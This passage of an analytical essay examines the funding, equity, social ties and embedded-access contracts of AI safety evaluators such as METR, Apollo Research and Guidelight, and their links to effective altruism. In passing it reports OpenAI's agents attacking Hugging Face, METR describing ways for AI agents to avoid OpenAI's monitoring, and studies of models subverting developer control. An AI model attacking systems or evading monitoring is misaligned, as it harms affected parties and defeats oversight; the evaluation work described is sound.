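Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, gave the best-known estimate of what this wealth could mean for charities. Interviewed by Smith (2026) in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, he said giving might rise by roughly $40 billion a year if Anthropic and OpenAI went public and the donors spent 10 percent of their assets each year. He compared this to four or five Gates Foundations, but noted that it would still be less than a tenth of American philanthropy.

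Berger was restating a model by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe. In May 2026 she estimated that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees would have about $370 billion for philanthropy. The calculation is simple:

$370 billion × 10 percent = $37 billion a year.

The estimate of $370 billion in assets looks plausible. The founders' pledge and the OpenAI Foundation's stake together come to about $242 billion at the valuations above, without counting any employees' money. The 10 percent annual spending rate is much less certain. The OpenAI Foundation planned to spend $1 billion in its first year, which is under 1 percent of its stake. Foundations often start slowly, and this one has promised $25 billion over time for disease and AI resilience. But if the other donors also spent 1 percent, the total would be $3.7 billion a year rather than $37 billion.

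History also suggests a lower figure. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told Pollard that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe", though he thought AI donors might feel more urgency than earlier ones. Ransohoff thought annual giving could also go higher, approaching $100 billion, if valuations doubled and donors spent faster, according to The Next Web's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*.

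Even one percent of $37 billion would be $370 million a year, nearly twice all the known early funding in the table. It is unclear whether there are enough capable founders to use that much, since Coefficient already had to encourage Jain to ask for more.

### Whether new donors would bring independence

A nonprofit with more donors should more easily survive a disagreement with any one of them. Thousands of Anthropic employees choosing separately would, in theory, be a much broader donor base than Coefficient and SFF, though they share an employer and many may rely on the same advisers. Olson notes that Anthropic's founders and some of its staff have close ties to effective altruism, and Semafor's *Tech IPOs set up windfall for effective-altruist philanthropy* (2026) predicted that the listings would bring the movement tens of billions of dollars.

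Smith calls Coefficient a favorite of Anthropic executives and one of the two main organizations that will probably distribute the new wealth. It used to depend almost entirely on Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, but in 2025 it directed more than $200 million from other donors, Tuna said in a conversation published by Stanford PACS (2026). If Anthropic employees give through Coefficient, a nonprofit it funds could depend on both an EA funder and Anthropic's share price.

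Berger rejected the idea that Coefficient is the "Anthropic Foundation", and he told Smith that many of its staff come from outside effective altruism. He also said he had basically no idea how much Anthropic's donors would give through Coefficient, because they are separate individuals who haven't decided yet. Coefficient has funded scrutiny of the labs, including a $36 million grant to Redwood Research, one of the two outside groups that investigated the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. But most of Coefficient's money so far came from Facebook, so we can't infer from Redwood's work how a funder would behave if most of its money came from the companies under investigation.

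The Next Web pointed out a financial risk that exists even if donors never interfere. If the labs' shares fell sharply, there would be less money to examine the labs, perhaps just when an accident had made that work more urgent. ARC's returned grant is a small example of what can happen when a nonprofit relies on a fortune that disappears. Donors can reduce this risk by selling shares early and making multi-year grants, but a donor who expects the shares to keep rising has a reason to wait.

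Donors' financial interests could also affect what a nonprofit feels free to publish. An evaluator funded by the OpenAI Foundation could reduce the value of its funder's assets by reporting a serious fault in an OpenAI model. A donor who owns Anthropic shares would benefit from mild findings about Claude and harsh findings about its competitors. Evaluators know about these interests, so donors could influence them without asking for anything. METR avoids this conflict by refusing gifts from employees of frontier AI companies, which rules out one of the fastest-growing sources of money in its field.

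The source of funding matters less for organizations that don't judge particular companies. A mathematical result from ARC or RESI is correct or incorrect regardless of who paid for it, although donors could still influence which problems the researchers choose. Funding matters more for AVERI and Guidelight, because other people have to trust their standards.

Founders can avoid both kinds of dependence by raising money from established foundations and governments. METR won their support with a strong record, which someone who left a lab last month doesn't have. Most of the new wealth is also not yet available, since many Anthropic employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. For now, founders without savings or a wealthy acquaintance still have good reason to start with Coefficient Giving or SFF.

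## Ties that founders keep to their former employers

A founder whose nonprofit takes no money from the AI industry may still own shares in a former employer, need its permission to test its models, have friends there, or hope to work there again. Any of these ties could make the nonprofit too lenient toward the company, and shares could also make it too harsh on the company's rivals. The ties matter most for METR, AVERI and Guidelight, because people rely on them to judge AI companies or to decide how others should judge those companies.

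### Shares in a former employer

Guidelight refuses money from AI companies and their staff, but this rule does not cover wealth that a founder already had. Steven Adler, one of its two founders, has disclosed owning OpenAI equity.

How much the shares matter depends on what Guidelight publishes. Suppose a founder holds $2 million of equity, and a low grade would reduce the company's value by 0.1 percent. The founder would lose

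$2 million × 0.001 = $2,000,

which few people would risk a reputation to avoid. But if a strict standard became law and reduced the company's value by 10 percent, the loss would be $200,000. Readers should therefore worry more about equity when Guidelight writes standards than when it grades companies, even though a generous grade would look more suspicious.

Selling the shares would solve the problem, but shares in a private company are hard to sell. OpenAI reportedly plans to go public in 2027 or sooner, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), an update from the campaign against the company's restructuring. Another remedy is recusal. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* bars anyone with a financial interest in a company from working on that company's evaluation. Recusal is harder for Guidelight, because Adler's knowledge of OpenAI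 is part of what it offers.

Adler has disclosed holding equity in OpenAI, so readers can discount a favorable grade, but they can't know by how much. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets a stricter standard, which Adler would not meet for OpenAI, that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate. The bias is probably small, though, because Adler has often criticized OpenAI in public and anyone can check Guidelight's grades against the evidence.

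Other former employees may be in the same position. OpenAI promised in 2024 not to cancel its critics' vested equity, which removed a threat that could have silenced them. The promise also let them keep a financial interest in the company, unless they have since sold their equity.

### Gifts from lab staff and free use of models

METR bans gifts from frontier lab employees, including gifts made at their direction. Otherwise, an employee could ask a charitable fund to send the money. AVERI accepts gifts from current employees who are not executives. Executives are the right people to exclude first because they have the most power over an auditor's access and probably the most to lose from a bad audit. But an ordinary employee can also own enough shares to care about the result.

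Neither rule covers investors. METR has taken money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donor, Jaan Tallinn, also invested early in Anthropic. The fund supplies only a small part of METR's money, and the connection is public, but it is still odd for METR to turn away $100 from a junior engineer at Anthropic while accepting much more from an early investor in the company.

Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, points out a similar gap in AEF-1, the industry's own minimum standard, which AVERI staff helped write. The standard allows an evaluator's donors to have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. It requires evaluators to disclose if a competitor of the company they are evaluating owns part of them, but does not expressly forbid a competitor from controlling them.

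AI companies also support some of these nonprofits by offering them free use of models. METR has never accepted funding from AI companies, but it acknowledges using "significant free tokens" from them for evaluations, research and engineering. (Companies charge for their models by the token, a short piece of text.) Brundage says that Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab have offered AVERI free credits for using their models.

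When METR uses free tokens from a company to test that company's model, the company covers only part of the cost of the test. Free tokens for general research and engineering are closer to a gift, since METR would otherwise have to buy them. A company could stop providing tokens after a harsh report. Having several suppliers reduces this risk, and a nonprofit that took no free tokens would avoid it.

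Apollo Research thinks companies should pay evaluators fairly, and it generally charges market rates. It refuses any job in which the payment depends on the result, and it also refuses grants and investments from companies it evaluates or expects to evaluate.

| Organization | Money from AI companies | Gifts from lab staff | Free use of models |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Has taken none | Refuses | Uses it for evaluations, research and engineering |
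| AVERI | No frontier lab among its named donors | Accepts them, except from executives | Five companies have offered it |
| Guidelight | Refuses | Refuses | Unknown |
| Apollo Research | Generally charges market rates; refuses other grants from companies it evaluates | Unknown | Unknown |

A fee makes the exchange clear and helps the evaluator afford good staff, but an evaluator that relies on fees needs customers to come back. Donations remove that pressure, and METR says independent funding has been crucial to its choice of research. METR still depends on companies' cooperation as much as Apollo does.

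### Friends and future jobs

METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. It has also worked from Constellation, a shared research center in Berkeley that hosts some lab staff. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) quotes the disclosure about social ties and concludes that METR is not a meaningful check. Gyges argues that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has.

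Gyges compares METR with an accounting firm. Accountants generally have a conflict of interest if they have lived with or dated the people they audit. Gyges thinks that by that standard METR would probably have to recuse itself from evaluating Anthropic.

The comparison describes METR's ties fairly, but it is less useful as a rule. There are many accountants, so a firm can usually find one who has never met the client. Far fewer people can evaluate a frontier model, and many of them have worked together, studied together or shared an office. METR could still keep the people with the closest ties off a particular assessment. Its policy is to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and disclose the rest in its reports.

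Friendship would probably affect an assessment most where the evidence is unclear. An evaluator can't easily ignore a model that breaks out of its test environment, but might accept a friend's innocent explanation for a gap in the records. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes much of the confidential evidence as open to several plausible interpretations, so friendship could bias the evaluator's judgment even if everyone involved is honest.

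The hope of a job at the company could have a similar effect. Bak-Coleman imagines an evaluator who has left an AI company and given his shares to his sister. The company then offers him a job at four times his salary in the middle of an evaluation. AEF-1's check on employment would not cover the pending offer. It also omits recent employment and past consulting, and covers relatives, friends and colleagues only weakly. The omission of recent employment is awkward for industry-origin nonprofits because their founders all used to work at a lab.

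Some evaluators move to labs. Mikita Balesni helped found Apollo Research before joining OpenAI, which Apollo is now assessing. An evaluator who expects to apply to a lab has reason to avoid embarrassing its executives. Such moves need not make evaluators lenient, though, since a lab's safety team might most want to hire the person who found its worst mistake. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists conflict disclosures and cool-off periods among its protocols for outside assessors.

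### METR inside Anthropic

The contracts that give evaluators access are the strongest remaining tie, because the company can end them. In September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators employee-like access. The six METR staff who received it in October work in the company's offices with its equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Because Anthropic has no veto over their reports, Boero (2026) wrote in the headline of *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that the company would not be able to silence them.

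In its November assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for those conclusions. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether its findings depended on that material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

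This was a change from the spring, when METR assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* says that, with noted exceptions, none of the redacted information was important to its conclusions.

The redactions may well have been reasonable, since details of how to automate AI research are among Anthropic's most valuable secrets. But they make METR's independence more important. When METR publishes mainly its conclusions, skeptics can't fully check its reasoning and have to trust its judgment, including its judgment about people its staff may know socially.

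METR's conclusions still caused Anthropic some trouble. The report raised concern about how close the leading companies were to AI that builds better AI, and some people called for new regulation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An evaluator that mainly wanted to please Anthropic would probably have written a less alarming report.

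### OpenAI's four assessors

Sam Altman had also promised "employee-like access" in September. On November 16 OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. The table compares the terms, which vary a good deal, with those of METR's agreement at Anthropic, using the announcements and excerpts collected by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

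| Evaluator | Work | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risk assessments by six staff with employee-like access | Anthropic can require redactions |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a second study, of monitoring, is provisionally agreed | OpenAI can redact confidential information |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Six staff for four months, studying whether models try to subvert their developers' control | OpenAI can request redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavorable |
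| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December, reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests | OpenAI can request redactions; no results on models used only inside the company |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Monitoring and debugging training runs | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will publish some |

OpenAI can also delay publication. In September, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company's principles for assessors include time to fix a problem before the assessor describes it. Security researchers commonly give companies this time so that attackers cannot use a flaw before it is fixed. But the company can also announce the fix first and make the problem sound smaller than it was.

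Apollo's agreement also bars it from publishing what it learns in conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. If an employee approaches Apollo without prior approval, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This requirement would discourage an employee who wants to report a problem quietly, particularly after OpenAI fired three safety researchers.

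Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access to OpenAI was very narrow and that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees, who she said "help you find your blind spots." None could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, where staff discuss their work. Tomek Korbak, one of the three researchers OpenAI fired, called Altman's September promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to walk back quietly. Korbak is in a dispute with OpenAI, but Transluce, one of the assessors, also acknowledges in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

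OpenAI told NPR that embedded evaluations have no standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. It added that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. Starting small is reasonable for a pilot, which is not what Altman had described.

By early December, Apollo was complaining publicly. Alex Meinke, its head of research, said OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training" (Faisal, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, 2026). OpenAI called this a mischaracterization. Researchers at Nightingale warned that the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding (EconoTimes, *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, 2026). Von Arx founded Nightingale, so this warning is not independent of Von Arx's own criticism.

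Apollo could complain because it had negotiated the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) presents this right as an essential part of the agreement. Transluce will report what access it asked for and what OpenAI refused. These rights allow both organizations to make a refusal public, but not to force OpenAI to grant access.

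Future access is harder to deal with, and Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1 cannot address it. Transluce takes no payment for the pilot, but it wants access for a fuller assessment, which it and OpenAI plan for early 2027. They have not settled the details, so Transluce will be finishing its first report at about the time it needs OpenAI to agree to the second.

### Christiano's seat at OpenAI

Transluce can take disputes over access or redactions to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will also receive the unredacted findings. Paul Christiano joined the committee in September 2026, when he became a director of the foundation. He is also a non-voting observer on the board of OpenAI's business, which the foundation controls.

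The committee can require safety changes to a model or halt its release. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit that it had formally asked for delays twice, and that its requests for information had delayed other models. But its members work part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. Christiano can understand a technical report without much help, so he should be especially useful to a committee like this.

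Christiano's appointment also seems to meet a commitment OpenAI made when it restructured, that within a year at least one director besides Kolter would serve only on the nonprofit's board. OpenAI had not yet named anyone when Not For Private Gain wrote its update. Christiano is not entirely an outsider to the company, since he is a nonvoting observer on its board, but he does not owe its shareholders a director's duties.

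Christiano remains a senior technical adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government body that tests frontier models. The OpenAI Foundation says he will recuse himself there from everything related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations. The second recusal is sensible because a director of OpenAI's parent should not help the government judge a competitor such as Anthropic. But it also means the center loses much of his work, since much of what he did there was evaluating models.

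The foundation's announcement mentions recusals only for Christiano's government job, but he also has possible conflicts involving ARC and METR. He founded ARC and is its executive director again, as he announced in *Returning to ARC*, and the foundation plans to fund basic safety research of the kind ARC does. He should stay out of any decision about a grant to ARC. His wife, Ajeya Cotra, works at METR, which is assessing OpenAI. If METR appealed to the committee over a redaction, Christiano would be helping to settle a dispute between his wife's employer and the company he oversees. He would have reason to favor either side, so recusing himself would protect both.

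### METR's October review of Anthropic

Anthropic has been accused of capturing METR, meaning that METR has come to serve the company it is supposed to check. If the accusation is true, one could roughly predict what METR will publish. On October 20, 2026, METR published its review of a section of Anthropic's risk report. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models (those pursuing aims their developers did not intend) was low.

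METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right. It based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, not on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and had little confidence that its own methods would have detected a higher risk.

The agreement tells us almost nothing about capture. If the risk really was low, an honest evaluator and a captured one would both say so. The criticism is more informative, and how much it should change a reader's mind depends on how often a captured evaluator would write something similar. Suppose a reader begins by thinking capture and independence equally likely, and thinks an independent evaluator is three times as likely to publish a review this critical. The chance that METR is independent then becomes

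3 / (3 + 1) = 75 percent.

If the reader thinks an independent evaluator is only one and a half times as likely to publish it, the answer is 1.5 / (1.5 + 1) = 60 percent.

There is a case for the lower figure. Unqualified praise from METR would be of little use to Anthropic, so even a friendly evaluator has reason to include criticism. Complaints about the quality of a report also harm the company less than a finding that its models are dangerous. Anthropic went public the following month at a record valuation, which suggests investors were not very worried.

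METR's decision to publish an unfavorable finding about Anthropic a few weeks before the listing favors the higher figure. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Outsiders could not have discovered this if METR had left it out. METR also criticized OpenAI the same week, describing several ways for AI agents to avoid the company's monitoring, so it does not seem to have favored either company.

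The review covered Anthropic's models as of July, before the six METR staff moved into the company's offices, so it cannot show how working there for months will affect their judgment. It also cannot show that METR would detect deliberate deception. In an earlier review of Anthropic's claims, METR acknowledged that it had assumed some of the company's answers were in good faith, and that its methods would not work against a developer trying to game them.

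A better test is coming, because METR agreed that the risk is low mainly on the grounds that the models' abilities are limited, and those abilities are growing quickly. If Anthropic's models become much more capable while its safeguards stay about the same, METR should stop agreeing. It would then have to contradict Anthropic on the main conclusion while METR staff were still working in the company's offices.

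## How far the founders overlap with effective altruism

A nonprofit can be independent of its founder's old employer and still depend on effective altruism (EA) for money, staff and many of its ideas. If former lab employees had their own network for founding nonprofits, most founders would have had no tie to EA before joining a lab, their first donations would come mainly from outside EA, and they would hire mainly from the labs.

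Hiring is the easiest of these to check, and it is evidence against a network separate from effective altruism. Only one of the AI Futures Project's seven staff lists a job at a frontier lab, and Resolution introduced only one of its seven founders as having worked at one. Guidelight's founders both came from OpenAI, but a member of its research staff previously worked at GovAI and at Forethought, a research group where William MacAskill, one of EA's founders, works, according to MATS's *Joseph Kwon (Joe)*. METR has hired from both the labs and EA, taking Joe Benton from Anthropic and Ajeya Cotra from Open Philanthropy.

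Pay probably explains part of this. A nonprofit can't match a lab's equity, and people who chose their careers for EA reasons are more likely to accept the loss. Even former lab colleagues who trust each other might not be able to afford to work together at a nonprofit.

### Coding the nine organizations

The table answers four questions about each nonprofit:

- Did a founder who had worked at a lab have a job, grant or public role in an EA organization before joining it?
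- Did the nonprofit get money from an EA-rooted funder in its first two years?
- Did a co-founder or board member come from an EA organization?
- Has a founder publicly identified with the movement?

"No" means that a fairly full public record shows no such tie, and "unknown" means that the record is too thin to tell.

| Nonprofit | Prior tie | Early EA funding | Co-founder or board member from EA | Public identification |
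|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| METR | Unknown | Yes | Unknown | Unknown |
| AI Futures Project | Yes | Yes | Unknown | Unknown |
| AVERI | Yes | Yes | Unknown | Unknown |
| Guidelight | No | Unknown | Yes | Unknown |
| Sampura Research | No | Yes | Unknown | Unknown |
| Resolution | No | Yes | Unknown | Unknown |
| RESI (provisional) | No | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Center for Tomorrow | No | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

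More than half of the answers are "unknown", mostly in the last two columns. Small nonprofits often publish little about their boards, and few people say publicly which movements they belong to. The first two columns are therefore much more useful.

Several answers were close calls. ARC gets a "yes" for its board because Buck Shlegeris, a director, used to help choose grants for EA Funds. Jonas Vollmer had co-founded an EA organization before becoming an early executive of the AI Futures Project, but an executive is not necessarily a co-founder or director. METR counts as having early EA funding because Open Philanthropy funded ARC when METR was a team there, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund funded METR about two years after it became independent. Geoffrey Irving gets a "no" because he worked on computer graphics for films, and then on machine learning at Google, before joining OpenAI.

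Guidelight has a "yes" because of Page Hedley, who was AI program director at Longview Philanthropy until April 2025, according to The Org's *Page Hedley*. Hedley took that job after leaving OpenAI, so it does not count as a prior tie for Guidelight.

### What people call themselves

Christiano is the only founder who has clearly and publicly identified with effective altruism. In the early 2010s he wrote a blog called *Rational Altruist* about how to do the most good. The others may have avoided the label or never needed it.

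People who share the movement's ideas but do not want its name often call themselves "EA adjacent". The phrase has become common enough to attract some mockery, and a few people pointedly reject it. In *Neel Nanda's Quick takes*, Nanda condemned the fraud at FTX but wrote that he still identifies as an effective altruist, not as EA adjacent. He is a safety researcher at Google DeepMind and has not founded a nonprofit on the roster. Since he thought this was worth announcing, many of his colleagues probably hold similar views but keep quiet about them.

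80,000 Hours, the movement's main podcast, interviewed Daniel Kokotajlo in September 2025 as the founder of the AI Futures Project. He returned in July 2026 to explain Plan A, in an interview summarized by Rodriguez and Cox (2026). The interviews connect him to the movement but do not show that he considers himself a member, so his answer stays "unknown".

Steven Adler and Miles Brundage both have ties to a different movement, progress studies, which looks for ways to speed up scientific and economic progress. The Roots of Progress Institute lists Adler as a fellow. In July 2025, he published an essay in his newsletter, *Clear-Eyed AI*, arguing that AI safety and progress don't have to conflict. Brundage is a senior fellow at the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, where he studies how governments can speed up beneficial AI, according to the institute's page about him.

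This is weak evidence of distance from effective altruism. In *The EA-Progress Studies War is Here, and It’s a Constructive Dialogue!*, Collier and Crawford trace effective altruism and progress studies to the same mixture of Californian technologists and policy-minded economists. The movements disagree about how much to fear new technology, but someone can easily know people in both, and Open Philanthropy has funded IFP.

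### Three ways to count

The share of founders who count as EA-linked depends mostly on how strictly "EA-linked" is defined. Under a strict definition, only founders with prior ties to EA count. A middle definition adds founders whose nonprofits got most of their early money from funders with roots in EA. A loose definition includes every founder with any "yes" in the table.

| Rule | Nonprofits counted | Share of nine |
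|---|---|---|
| Strict | ARC, AI Futures Project, AVERI | 33 percent |
| Middle | The same, plus Resolution | 44 percent |
| Loose | All except RESI and the Center for Tomorrow | 78 percent |

Because there are only nine organizations, reclassifying one changes a share by 11 percentage points. The next table shows the effect of some plausible changes.

| Change | Strict | Middle | Loose |
|---|---|---|---|
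| None | 33% | 44% | 78% |
| Brundage's fellowship at Oxford counts as an ordinary academic job | 22% | 33% | 78% |
| Beth Barnes turns out to have had a prior tie | 44% | 56% | 78% |
| Coefficient Giving turns out to have supplied most of Sampura's money | 33% | 56% | 78% |
| Hedley's job at Longview does not count | 33% | 44% | 67% |
| RESI does not qualify for the roster | 38% | 50% | 88% |

The strict share ranges from roughly a fifth to under half across these cases. That range is wide, but it rules out the views that nearly all the founders came from effective altruism or that hardly any did. The middle share is less dependable because outsiders don't know who provided most of the first-year funding for Guidelight, RESI or the Center for Tomorrow. If EA-rooted donors did, the middle share would be much higher.

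The loose share depends on treating Coefficient Giving as an EA funder, which is open to dispute. In *Ozzie Gooen's Shortform*, Gooen, who runs a small forecasting nonprofit, asked for more public clarity about Coefficient's relationship to EA. His impression was that it funded the large majority of EA activity but did not claim to be strongly EA itself, while many people in the movement assumed that it was. If Coefficient did not count, Sampura and Resolution would lose their only known ties to EA. The loose share would then fall to five in nine (56 percent) and the middle share to 33 percent. Counting Coefficient still seems right, whatever its staff now call themselves, because it came to fund AI safety through EA reasoning about which problems matter most.

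### Ties before the lab and money after it

Founders with a "yes" for funding can have quite different histories. Christiano, Kokotajlo and Brundage had roles in EA circles before working at a lab, and each later founded a nonprofit that took EA money. Rishub Jain worked at DeepMind for about seven years and got a grant from Coefficient only after he had decided to leave.

In the years before he worked at OpenAI, Christiano found people in the effective altruism movement to discuss AI risk with, built a reputation among them and formed a long relationship with a future donor. Jain had chosen his research problem and worked in the same company as his co-founder, Joshua Jacob, before Coefficient was involved. Coefficient affected how big Sampura became, but that doesn't explain why Jain wanted to do this work or whom he trusted to do it with. Because EA funders can also give grants to strangers,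 only ties from before the lab suggest that founders came out of the same group of people.

The table itself shows how little a funding tie reveals about a founder's past. All three nonprofits with a known prior tie took EA money. So did three of the other six, and the remaining three are unknown, so the rate among those six is between 50 and 100 percent. Learning that a nonprofit has EA funding therefore multiplies the odds of a prior tie by at most

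100 percent / 50 percent = 2.

Someone who started with an estimate of 50 percent would raise it to 67 percent at most, and would stay at 50 percent if the three unknown cases also had EA funding.

A founder's earlier tie to effective altruism doesn't prove that it led to the nonprofit. According to IFP, Brundage worked at a US government energy research agency before his Oxford fellowship and has a doctorate in science and technology policy. That background alone might well have led him to run OpenAI's policy research. The evidence for a link is stronger for Kokotajlo, who wrote long AI scenarios at the Center on Long-Term Risk before OpenAI hired him and returned to writing them after he left OpenAI.

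Hedley's EA-linked jobs, by contrast, came after OpenAI and before Guidelight. In one of them, Hedley founded and ran Foretell, a forecasting platform for policymakers, according to The Org. EA circles are therefore not known to have helped Hedley get into OpenAI. They may have played a large part in making Guidelight possible, since Longview works with donors, but Guidelight's donors are not public.

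Joe Carlsmith has followed part of Christiano's path. He joined Open Philanthropy full time at the beginning of 2019 and came to lead the team that examined the beliefs behind its priorities, as he explains in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*. An early summary of the hypotheses the team investigated was "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad." If he left Anthropic to start a nonprofit, he would have a prior tie to effective altruism by any definition.

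The order of events also differs by date. Three of the four nonprofits that started before 2026 have a founder with a known prior tie, and none of the five that started or launched in 2026 does. If three ties fell at random among nine organizations, the chance that all three would land among the oldest four is

C(4,3) / C(9,3) = 4 / 84 ≈ 5 percent,

where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose *k* things from *n*. This probably makes the pattern look stronger than it is, because it became visible only after the coding. The earlier founders are also better known, so an old EA fellowship or student group is easier to find in their records than in Jain's. But it does fit what happened at the labs. In 2016 hardly anyone outside EA and its neighbors was planning a career around the dangers of advanced AI. By 2026 an engineer could become worried simply by working on the models.

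### Safety nonprofits without lab founders

These shares are hard to interpret without knowing how common EA ties are among AI safety nonprofits in general. Redwood Research, Epoch AI and the Center for AI Safety are useful comparisons because they are well known and were not founded by former lab employees. Redwood works on controlling AI systems that might be untrustworthy, Epoch measures trends in AI, and the Center for AI Safety does research and advocacy. Because their founders had not joined one of the labs, a prior tie here means one from before the organization became independent.

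| Nonprofit | Prior tie | Early EA funding | Co-founder or board member from EA | Public identification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redwood Research | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Epoch AI | Yes | Yes | Unknown | Unknown |
| Center for AI Safety | Yes | Yes | Unknown | No |

Open Philanthropy gave early funding to Redwood Research, Epoch and the Center for AI Safety. Buck Shlegeris, who co-founded Redwood, had worked on EA grants and outreach. Epoch started as a project hosted and administered by Rethink Priorities, an EA research group. Dan Hendrycks, the Center for AI Safety's director, had an Open Philanthropy fellowship as a doctoral student. He credits 80,000 Hours with steering him toward AI safety, but has denied being an advocate of effective altruism.

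All three therefore count as EA-linked under every rule, compared with a third of the industry-origin nonprofits under the strict rule. The comparison is slightly unfair because this group's founders could form a tie at any time before founding their nonprofits, while the lab founders had to have one before joining a lab. If the lab founders' ties can also date from any time before founding, Hedley's jobs qualify and the industry-origin share rises to four in nine, or 44 percent, which is still far below this group's 100 percent.

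Three organizations are a very small baseline, though. If seven of these twelve nonprofits have ties to effective altruism and lab origins make no difference, the chance that all three in the comparison group would be among the seven is 35 in 220, or about 16 percent. The choice of groups matters more than their number, because all three concentrate mainly on severe risks from advanced AI, the area that effective altruists helped to build. A baseline that included groups like the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies and the harm AI already does, would have a much lower share with such ties.

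The rule also assigns a prior tie to some people whom few would call effective altruists. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave $2.4 million for AI safety research to Yoshua Bengio's institute in Montreal. Because of that grant, his new nonprofit, LawZero, would count as having a prior tie if it were in the comparison group, even though Bengio had been a leading AI researcher for decades. For years Open Philanthropy was almost the only large donor in the field, so a grant from it often shows only that the recipient was working on AI safety early.

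The founders' former colleagues provide another baseline. Howie Lempel listed thirteen people who left OpenAI for Anthropic and called three of them, or 23 percent, effective altruists. He was judging their identity rather than checking their employment, and his list was incomplete. The founders' strict share is only slightly higher, so leaving to start a nonprofit may not select for effective altruists much more strongly than working on safety at OpenAI did.

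### The case that effective altruism is the common source

The best argument for a single network is that effective altruists and their Berkeley neighbors influenced the labs before anyone left them. According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety*, connections between AI safety and the young EA movement grew stronger in 2013. The Foundational Research Institute started that year and later became the Center on Long-Term Risk, where Kokotajlo worked. The link to DeepMind is older. Justen points out in *A guide to the AI tribes* that the man most responsible for warning the world about extinction from AI also helped launch the company. The man is apparently Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who introduced DeepMind's founders to the investor Peter Thiel.

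Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI and 80,000 Hours' career advice then strengthened the movement's connections with the labs. On this view, a founder who became worried about AI at work may have picked up that worry from colleagues the movement had sent there. The table would miss such a founder because it records jobs and grants but not friendships, reading groups or informal conversations. It also relies on people to mention EA organizations in their biographies, and they have had a reason to leave them out since FTX collapsed.

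Institutions that effective altruists started or fund also provide much of what a new nonprofit needs, including its first grant, its early staff and, for Kokotajlo, a large podcast audience. People who explain the field to outsiders often have ties to the same funders. Justen, who wrote his guide as a talk for journalists, discloses that his employer, the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, gets funding from Coefficient.

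Outsiders often link AI safety to effective altruism. Schneier on Security's *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* (2023) describes the AI debate as a fight between deeply divided camps, and connects some of those who fear distant catastrophes with effective altruism and longtermism, the view that people alive now should give great weight to the far future. ITPro Today's *Doomsday to Utopia* reports that many people in AI safety have ties to communities like EA, but warns that the groups are fluid and that insiders disagree even about basic definitions.

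These press guides are good evidence of how the field looks from outside, but poor evidence about particular founders. The phrase "many have ties" is consistent with any share in the tables above. The argument from influence has a related weakness, because it fits almost any case. If working near effective altruists is enough to make someone part of the network, then everyone who has worked on safety at OpenAI belongs to it, and membership no longer predicts what a person will think. Membership would not explain why Brundage supports audits even if AI is an ordinary technology, or why Kokotajlo wants the United States and China to hold AI back for a decade.

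### The case for a network from the labs

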